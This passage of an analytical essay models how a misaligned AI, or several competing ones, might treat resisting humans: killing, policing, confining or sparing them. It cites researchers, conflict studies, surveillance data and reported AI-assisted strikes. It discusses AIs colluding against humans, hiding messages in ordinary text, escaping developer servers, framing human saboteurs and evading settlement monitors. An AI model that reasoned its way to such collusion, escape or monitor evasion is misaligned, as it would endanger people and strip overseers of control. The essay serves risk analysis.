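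If neither AI actor values living humans, killing them brings the smallest loss for both, 0.05 for the weaker actor and 0.00001 for the stronger. Greater power therefore protects humans only if the AI places some value on them, though a stronger AI needs to value them far less. The weaker actor would police humans if it valued them at more than 0.10, and the stronger one if it valued them at more than 0.00004.

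If the weaker AI actor's losses from ignoring attacks were below 0.13, and its other options stayed the same, it would put up with the attacks, so resistance would get people killed only above that level. Even an AI actor that placed no value on humans would ignore their attacks if it would lose more by killing them, which is Barnett's case. But the example leaves out any gain from taking humans' land or energy, and a large enough gain would make killing worthwhile even if nobody resisted.

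The reaction of allies, which Greenblatt raises, would add to the weaker AI actor's loss from killing resisters. Suppose a massacre turned some collaborating governments against it, for a further loss of 0.03. Its total loss from killing would then be 0.16, compared with 0.15 from policing, so policing would be the better option for it. Human division can therefore save lives, because an AI actor that needs some humans has to consider how they will react to what it does to the others. The protection would disappear if the governments also wanted the resisters dead.

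An AI actor that expected to grow stronger would have reason to wait, since policing resisters would become easier. Human resisters would have reason to attack early, because their attacks can do the most damage while the AI actor is weak. Resistance is therefore most likely to provoke killing when it is also most likely to succeed.

#### Where the value of living humans could come from

The value in the table can reflect self-interest rather than affection. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that gives human welfare no weight but wants what humans produce. If the AI is patient, it takes only part of their output, much as a ruler who expects to collect taxes for decades avoids ruining the taxpayers. The worst outcome in the model occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI or escape to a rival, and the AI cares little about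 the future.

Thompson also describes a form of unarmed resistance in which people threaten to produce only enough to live on. An AI cannot steal goods that people have not yet made, so it would have to pay in advance to get more. Unlike sabotage, this threat gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, because killing them would end production.

The mechanism depends on human output remaining useful to the AI actor. MIRI points out that people did not keep trading with horses after they invented the car. An AI that could do every human job with fewer resources would gain nothing from a human promise to work, and a strike would not harm it. In the table, the value of living humans falls from 0.08 to 0.001 as the AI actor becomes stronger. If that value came entirely from labour, it might eventually fall to zero.

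The remaining value would then have to come from the AI's own preferences, or from someone else who would give it something in return for sparing humans. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the website of a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an AI wouldn't preserve humans just because doing so took few of its resources. You could easily keep forty-one stones in your house, but you probably don't. The 800 gigawatts needed to keep 8 billion people alive would be trivial for an AI that could harvest stars, but it would still prefer to use that energy for something it cared about more.

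Greenblatt is more hopeful. In the original notes he thought there was perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motivation would not be enough. A commenter objected that if preserving the Earth meant losing even one galaxy, an AI could use that galaxy for something it wanted much more. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, even if that share was large in absolute terms. He thinks most people would not kill a planet of aliens to gain an extra galaxy.

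Both kinds of AI could reasonably be said to care slightly about humans, but only one of them would spare humans. Nobody can yet tell which kind current training methods would produce.

### A rival AI built by humans

The table treats attacks as a steady loss. Soares's main worry is about a single event: someone builds a second superintelligence with different goals.

Suppose that under policing there is a probability q that humans build a rival during the century, and that the rival would take half of the stronger AI actor's resources. The expected loss is then 0.5q. Killing everyone would remove this risk but would otherwise leave the AI actor 0.00096 worse off than policing would. Policing is therefore better only if q is below about 0.002, or one in 500. For an AI actor that valued humans ten times less, q would have to be below about one in 10,000. If Christiano is right that a tiny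 security budget could reduce the risk to much less than one in a billion, a very slight concern for humans would be enough to save them.

An AI actor may be able to prevent a rival by monitoring hardware instead of everybody. Building a powerful AI today takes large numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to detect than the intentions of 8 billion people. MIRI itself wants governments to track the relevant hardware and allow advanced AI work only in a limited number of monitored and secured places. An AI actor could adopt the same plan, without the pervasive monitoring that Soares thinks is harder than killing. If human governments could make the plan work against AI companies, a superintelligence should find it easier.

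The plan would become less reliable if better methods let people build powerful systems with few chips. The AI actor might respond by restricting research as well as hardware, which would require watching many more people. Humans might also steal a copy of an existing system or persuade one of the AI actor's own copies to change sides.

A head start would help the AI actor too. MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. At that speed, a rival that started a year late would be ten thousand years of thought behind, although having to run experiments would narrow the gap. A rival that far behind would probably lose a war, but it could still do damage or offer humans a better deal in return for their help.

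A holdout state matters far more in this case than in ordinary sabotage. If a small country with few weapons had a chip factory and a hidden data centre, the AI actor might be unable to ignore it, even if its government promised never to attack anyone. That promise would be hard to check, and breaking it once could be enough to endanger the AI actor.

### Evidence on AI surveillance and protest

The police Shulman describes would take few resources and would harm few people other than those attacking the AI actor. Governments already use much less capable AI to control dissent, and their experience gives some idea of whether such policing is possible.

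Cheap surveillance has helped states control protest to some extent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. Places with more of it then had less unrest in conditions that would normally favour protest. A Reuters investigation of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, published the same year, found that Moscow's facial-recognition cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some people in the metro before they could reach a demonstration.

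Surveillance did not stop all protest. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions after a deadly fire in Ürümqi. Police used phone data to find some of them afterwards, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Preventing large, open protests is a different problem from finding a few saboteurs who hide.

Better surveillance can also make a government less willing to compromise. The political scientist Xu Xu found in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that digital surveillance in China led to more arrests of political activists and less local spending on public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to buy everyone else's support. An AI actor might respond the same way. Precise policing could save a village from reprisals but also remove the AI actor's reason to offer the village anything.

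Finding rare attackers in advance is much harder than controlling a crowd. With the earlier figure of 800 willing attackers in a population of 8 billion, an AI system that correctly flagged 99% of attackers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would list 792 attackers and about 8 million innocent people. About one person in 10,000 on the list would be an attacker. For the list to contain as many attackers as innocent people, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in ten million.

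An AI actor with Shulman's resources could avoid most of these mistakes by watching people closely and intervening only when someone began to prepare an attack. A weaker AI actor would have to choose between detaining millions of innocent people and letting some attacks happen. It would police precisely only if it cared enough about sparing innocent people to accept those attacks.

### AI targeting in Somalia, Syria and Iran

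Military targeting is a harsher test because mistakes kill people. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI to detect possible targets, such as people and vehicles, in drone footage and other data. The United States introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*. His analysis for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI reduced that harm.

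This does not prove that the AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret. But the result does not support the idea that better detection automatically protects civilians.

One attack that Shabibi describes shows that a system can detect a vehicle without identifying who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

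The best-known case is a missile strike on a primary school in the town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the 2026 Iran war. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

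The role of AI in the strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported that Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

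These accounts could all be partly true. A system can recommend a target from old information, a tired or hurried officer can approve it, and the software can still work as its makers intended. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Checking each target for an hour would have required around 42 people on duty at any time. That is a small number for a large military, so careful checking was still possible, though the speed of the campaign made it easy to skip.

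The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the US military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir was emphasising civilian protection by November. AI might prevent such mistakes, for example by noticing that a building on an old target list had become a school, but whether a military uses it this way depends on how much it wants to avoid killing civilians.

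A superintelligent AI actor would make fewer errors than Maven and could gather better information. But it would still have to decide how long to check a target before attacking, and a longer check would give a saboteur more time to escape. An AI actor that placed little value on the people nearby would accept a high risk of killing them, even if it could easily have learned who they were.

### Disarmament, confinement and permanent surveillance

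An AI actor could take away people's means to resist without killing them, by seizing advanced chips, closing weapons factories and restricting biological laboratories. This might be less intrusive than watching everyone, but it would create the commitment problem that Goldstein describes, because people who expected worse terms once they were weaker might fight before giving up their weapons.

If humanity started with only a 0.01 chance of victory, instead of the 0.3 in the running example, it would have much less to lose by disarming. Peaceful disarmament would therefore be hardest to achieve when human weapons were a serious threat, which is also when the AI actor would most want it.

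The AI actor might instead move people out of its way. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand its industry at full speed until it could build shelters, pause to bring people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. The shelters could keep people alive even if the AI then ruined the environment outside them.

Many people would refuse to move to the shelters, and the AI actor or a collaborating government would have to leave them behind or use force. People in the shelters would depend on the AI actor for food and air, so it could end any protest by cutting off either one. They would also be at risk from neglect, which killed tens of thousands of people in the South African camps. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might build shelters that kept them alive but did little else for them.

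Permanent surveillance would let people stay in their homes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagined a version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of a dangerous plot. An AI actor could use the same system to prevent all resistance, including strikes and political campaigns, for as long as it wanted.

This would help the AI actor enforce a settlement against humans, but make it harder for humans to hold the AI actor to it. Like disarmament, it would remove the threat of war that protects the human share, leaving people to rely on the AI actor's goodwill or on some other power.

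*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development continues as it is, a likely outcome is that humans survive and live well on fairly small resources but never regain control of their future. In the exchange with Shulman, Soares thought it unlikely that AIs would confine humans to the solar system at a low level of technology forever. Shulman replied that humans could have a small share of resources without either restriction, because an AI would give up little by avoiding both. Levin groups a tiny captive remnant of humanity with extinction, which is reasonable if almost everyone else has died but misleading if 8 billion people are living under guard.

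An AI actor might also stop resistance by altering people's minds so they no longer want to resist. Greenblatt counts this as death if it happens without informed consent and turns someone into an extremely different person. By his definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have caused human extinction, even though 8 billion people would still be biologically alive.

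## Human factions when several AI powers compete

An AI actor could confine people, watch them constantly or alter their minds only if no other power stopped it. The examples so far involve only one AI actor, so people who resisted it had nobody stronger to turn to. If several AI powers competed, a faction threatened by one might get protection, weapons or better terms from another.

### What a human ally is worth

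Suppose each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of its strength, so a small advantage in strength has a larger effect on the result. A human faction with a strength of 2 would then have a 0.04% chance of beating a single AI actor with a strength of 98. If there are instead two rival AI actors, each with a strength of 49, that expect to fight each other, either has a 52% chance of winning if the faction joins it and a 48% chance if the faction joins its opponent. If war leaves 80% of the resources for the winner, that difference of four percentage points is worth 3.2% of all resources to each rival, about a hundred times what the faction could expect to gain by fighting a single AI actor.

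The alliance also makes the faction a target. Once the faction has joined one AI, the other AI can restore even odds by destroying the faction, and would gain 0.016 by doing so. A single AI actor would gain only about 0.0003 by destroying the same people. The faction's ally has an equally strong reason to defend it but may not be able to.

This bargaining value would not last if the AIs outgrew the humans. If both rivals became a hundred times stronger and the faction did not, its support would be worth only about 0.0003 to them. Mohseni finds a similar limit for what humans produce. When several AIs bid for human cooperation, the human share rises until it equals what that cooperation adds to the winning AI's output. If an AI could produce 95% as much without humans, they would get at most 5%, and less if human groups undercut one another. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run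 by the same developer, might bargain as a single party.

### Mixed alliances, or AIs against humans

Barnett expects AIs to come into conflict with one another much as people do, with humans on both sides. He thinks wars happen mainly when the institutions that keep the peace fail, because agents with very different values can live under the same laws. On this view, picturing humans as one camp and AIs as the other makes little sense.

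A participant in the same discussion agreed that rogue AIs would probably look for human allies. For example, an AI might escape from OpenAI's servers and ally with North Korea. But the AIs still working for other governments might be misaligned too, and might not care much which side won.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs hostile to one another would still find it easier to deal with one another than with people. It suggests that very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do. They might also be able to inspect one another's code, build a joint successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, and hide messages in ordinary text. The essay's main argument depends only on the AIs being able to negotiate with one another faster and more often than humans can negotiate with them.

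Its example is a tribe that two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The nation considers the offer seriously, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. In those meetings it hints at the offer to win small arguments, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap less useful. Eventually the rival makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations divide the territory.

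The first reply to the essay was that AIs with some concern for humans would form a coalition around that concern, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Misaligned AIs might then form a weaker coalition out of necessity. Others point out that a single AI could expose a whole conspiracy by informing on the rest. Humans could reward it through courts they already intend to uphold, while AIs plotting to break the law would have to rely on one another's promises. Sceptics answer that people probably wouldn't offer the informer a large enough share of future resources and might not be able to tell which AI was informing honestly.

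Colonial history supports both sides. The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) made agreements with both the French and the English in 1701 and stayed mostly neutral for about half a century, while both empires courted them with gifts and trade. After Britain conquered Canada in 1760, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back on gifts to Native nations and restricted sales of gunpowder. France then ceded its claims to their land without consulting them, and in 1763 many nations around the Great Lakes went to war with Britain. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, by contrast, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African representatives present.

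The essay's argument is weakest while AIs still depend on human governments for power stations and chips, because a government that can cut off the electricity is hard to leave out of a negotiation. Mixed alliances therefore seem more likely early on, and less likely as AIs get better at making promises that only other AIs can check.

### Who was behind an attack

When several AI powers compete, one of them may have sponsored an attack that looks like the work of human saboteurs, or carried it out itself and left false clues. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberwar. A defender faces several possible attackers and has imperfect evidence about who attacked, or whether anyone did. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one. When one attacker becomes more aggressive,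 suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who can then attack with less risk.

For example, suppose an AI actor knows how many attacks each suspect makes but cannot tell who made any particular one, so it always retaliates against the more likely culprit. If human factions make four attacks a year, a rival AI can add three without becoming the main suspect. If they make 40, the rival can add 39, and the first AI will blame the humans for almost twice as many attacks as they made.

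Similar mistakes have happened before. In 1998, US officials investigating intrusions into military computers first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2016, Russian agencies that had hacked the Democratic National Committee pretended to be a lone Romanian hacker. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are most likely to imitate a party that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. A violent and careless human movement would therefore be a good disguise for an AI.

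Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose an AI actor retaliates whenever the chance that a rival AI is guilty of an attack is above 50%, and the first clues put that chance at 60%. If the actor investigates further, the chance rises to 80% in half of cases and falls to 40% in the other half, in which case it no longer retaliates. A guilty rival now escapes retaliation one time in three, and an innocent one three times in four. The investigation protects the wrongly accused but also makes attacking less risky. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, though it may be best to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

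Humans could use the same confusion against the AIs. A faction too weak to harm either of two rivals might attack one and make the attack look like the other's work. Cold War strategists used "catalytic war" to mean a war between great powers that a third party provoked.

### Who pays to police humans

Policing human attackers benefits every AI they might attack, including those that contribute nothing. Suppose each of four AI powers loses 0.02 of all resources to attacks, and one of them could stop the attacks by spending 0.04. This would save the four a total of 0.08, but an AI acting alone would spend 0.04 to save only 0.02 for itself. They need an agreement to contribute 0.01 each, and each would prefer the others to contribute.

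States behave this way towards one another's rebels. Salehyan (2010), in *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict*, notes that weak governments often treat foreign rebels on their soil as another country's problem, because fighting them would divert soldiers from threats of their own. Bhutan tried for years to persuade Indian insurgents to leave. In December 2003 its army attacked them with considerable Indian help, its first military action in 140 years.

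Free-riding might leave humans with more freedom, but it could also favour killing over policing. If an AI that did not value humans could kill the attackers and the people around them using 0.015 in resources, it would do so alone, because that would save it 0.02. The other three AIs might value those people highly, but the killer would ignore their loss unless they threatened to punish it. Punishment would also use resources, and each AI would again prefer that another do it.

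In Mohseni's model, when several AIs care about humans, each would rather another AI gave humans resources. In equilibrium, an AI gives nothing unless every AI that cares more about them has already given all it has. If AIs also grow in proportion to the resources they keep, the generous ones shrink relative to the rest. Mohseni concludes that one well-aligned AI would not be enough to keep humans better off than they were before AI.

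### Sponsors and sanctuaries

In the earlier example with four human groups, the AI actor could leave one group out of the settlement because containing it took only 0.03. A rival AI could make containment harder by arming the group or sheltering its fighters. If containment then took 0.10, more than the 0.08 available, the AI actor could no longer ignore the group, which would become a veto player.

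The sponsor may become one too. Cunningham (2010), in *Blocking Resolution*, examined the goals of states that had intervened in civil wars since the Second World War. Earlier research had assumed that states intervene to help one side win or to bring about negotiations. Cunningham found that states with an agenda of their own made wars substantially longer when they intervened. This effect was much larger than that of intervention in general, which suggests that such cases explain why earlier studies found that intervention prolongs wars.

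Cunningham gives two reasons. A settlement needs the approval of one more party, and that party has less incentive to negotiate because it suffers less from the fighting and expects to gain less from peace. An AI that lost 0.01 by supporting human rebels and gained 0.03 because they weakened its rival would be ahead by 0.02, so it would want at least that much to stop. The rebels might be losing far more, but the AI would have no reason to consider their losses. In his book on multi-party civil wars, he also found that wars with more veto players were more likely to involve genocide.

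Sanctuaries have similar effects. Salehyan's *Transnational Rebels* analysed civil conflicts from 1951 to 1999 and found that they lasted longer when rebels had bases abroad. Weak or rival neighbours and refugee communities contributed to rebellion. A government cannot easily monitor fighters across a border, so it is less sure what they could win and whether they would disarm after a deal. An AI actor with excellent surveillance of its own territory might likewise know little about a camp inside a rival's.

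The kind of help rebels receive also affects whether a war ends. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, found that wars were less likely to end when rebels received money and guns. Such support has many uses, so the government cannot tell how much stronger it makes the rebels. Computing power would be at least as hard to assess, since a faction could use it to run factories, plan attacks or train another AI.

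Sponsorship often brings the sponsors themselves into conflict. Salehyan listed 41 pairs of states in the 1990s and 2000s in which rebels from one had extensively used the other's territory. In 24 pairs the two states threatened or fought each other, in six they cooperated against the rebels, and in 11 they did neither. In most of the hostile pairs the host was deliberately supporting the rebels, so the rebels' presence was often a result of bad relations as well as a cause. But some hosts did not want a dispute. Thailand mostly ignored the ethnic insurgents from Myanmar on its territory, yet in February 2001 about 200 Myanmar troops crossed the border to attack them, and the clashes with Thai forces killed at least 20 people.

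A human faction cannot rely for long on an AI power that sponsors it against a rival. Iran stopped supporting Kurdish rebels in Iraq in March 1975, after Iraq made concessions in a border dispute, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks. In 1999, Sudan and Eritrea agreed to stop supporting each other's rebels. A treaty between AI powers might be good for most humans, but it could leave a human faction without its sponsor, facing an AI it had been attacking.

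### AIs that break the settlement

Rival AIs also make it harder to hold the AI side to an agreement. In Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that comply with a settlement leave humans a share of the resources, while violators leave them nothing. Monitors catch some violators and take part of their resources.

Suppose the human share is 10%, monitors catch half of the violators, and the penalty is 30% of a violator's resources. A compliant AI keeps 90% of its resources, while a violator loses 15% on average and keeps 85%, so violators grow more slowly and die out. In general, violators spread if the expected penalty is smaller than the share that compliant AIs leave to humans.

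The settlement is more fragile if the monitors come from the same AI population, because violators will not report one another. If half of the AIs are violators, the chance of catching each one falls from 50% to 25%. The expected penalty is then 7.5%, so a violator keeps 92.5%, more than a compliant AI does. Violators die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more.

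A larger human share lowers the tipping point, as the table shows for the same penalty and rate of detection.

| Human share | Violators take over if they exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 12% | 20% |
| 14% | 7% |

At 15% or more, violations would spread even if there were only a few violators at first. If humans had the 34% share used in the trust example, and outside monitors still caught half of the violators, the penalty would have to be at least 68% of a violator's resources.

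Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population. Humans are the obvious candidates, but more capable AIs may be better at hiding violations. Rivalry could help, since each AI power would have a reason to expose the others' violations unless it was committing the same ones.

Human saboteurs could unintentionally help the violators. Compliant AIs might work near people and be easier to attack, while violators hid out of reach. If attacks destroyed 6% of the resources that compliant AIs would otherwise have, those AIs would keep 84%, less than the 85% that violators keep. Violators would then spread even though the monitors were doing their job, and if saboteurs kept attacking whichever AIs they could reach, only violators might remain.

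These results assume that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Developers or governments could prevent this by deciding which systems to copy, while they remained in control.

### Would resistance start a war between AIs?

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano ranked war between AIs as the most likely cause of human extinction, mainly because speed matters much more in a war. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. That delay would barely reduce the total resources available to AIs, but an AI that expanded even a few days before a rival might get a much larger share.

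A race between two AIs could kill humans even if both AIs wanted them to live. For example, if both AIs wait for a month, humans survive and each AI gets 0.52, which is 0.5 for half of the resources plus 0.02 for the value it places on human survival. If only one waits, humans die, and the AI that went ahead gets 0.6 while the other gets 0.4. If neither waits, humans die and each gets 0.5. Each AI therefore does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Both waiting can be an equilibrium only if each values human survival at 0.10 or more. Christiano estimates that a single AI would give up at most a billionth of its resources by sparing humans, so in this example the race makes the level of concern needed about a hundred million times higher.

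His argument is plausible if the AIs are evenly matched and cannot trust one another to wait. Soares doubts they would be evenly matched, because he expects one AI to win quickly. They might also be able to trust one another to wait, since factories on that scale would be hard to hide and each AI could verify that the others were keeping to a short delay. Christiano ranked the causes but gave no probability for such a war. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists industrial expansion as the largest cause of death, but it is hard to test his ranking against this because a race between AIs would be one reason to expand at full speed.

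In this example humans die without having resisted anyone, and surrender would not save them. Resistance could still start the war. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008), in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, found that states in civil wars were substantially more likely to get into disputes with other states, mainly because states tried to influence the civil war's outcome by intervening or taking the fight across a border. Rwanda twice invaded its neighbour, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over Hutu rebels based there. The second invasion drew in armies from across Africa and led to millions of deaths.

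A few attackers can have the same effect when great powers are already close to war. In June 1914 a small group of Bosnian Serbs assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Serbian military intelligence officers had helped arm them, but the Serbian government had probably not ordered the attack. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible anyway, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war. Historians still disagree about how likely a general war would have been without the assassination.

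AI powers with a stable relationship would probably treat most sabotage as a nuisance, but over a long period even rare exceptions would matter. If there were 40 successful attacks a year and each had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war between AIs, the chance of war within a century would be about one in three. If the AIs also had a 1% chance each year of going to war for other reasons, the chance of that within a century would be about 63%. Ending all human resistance would then remove the smaller of the two risks.
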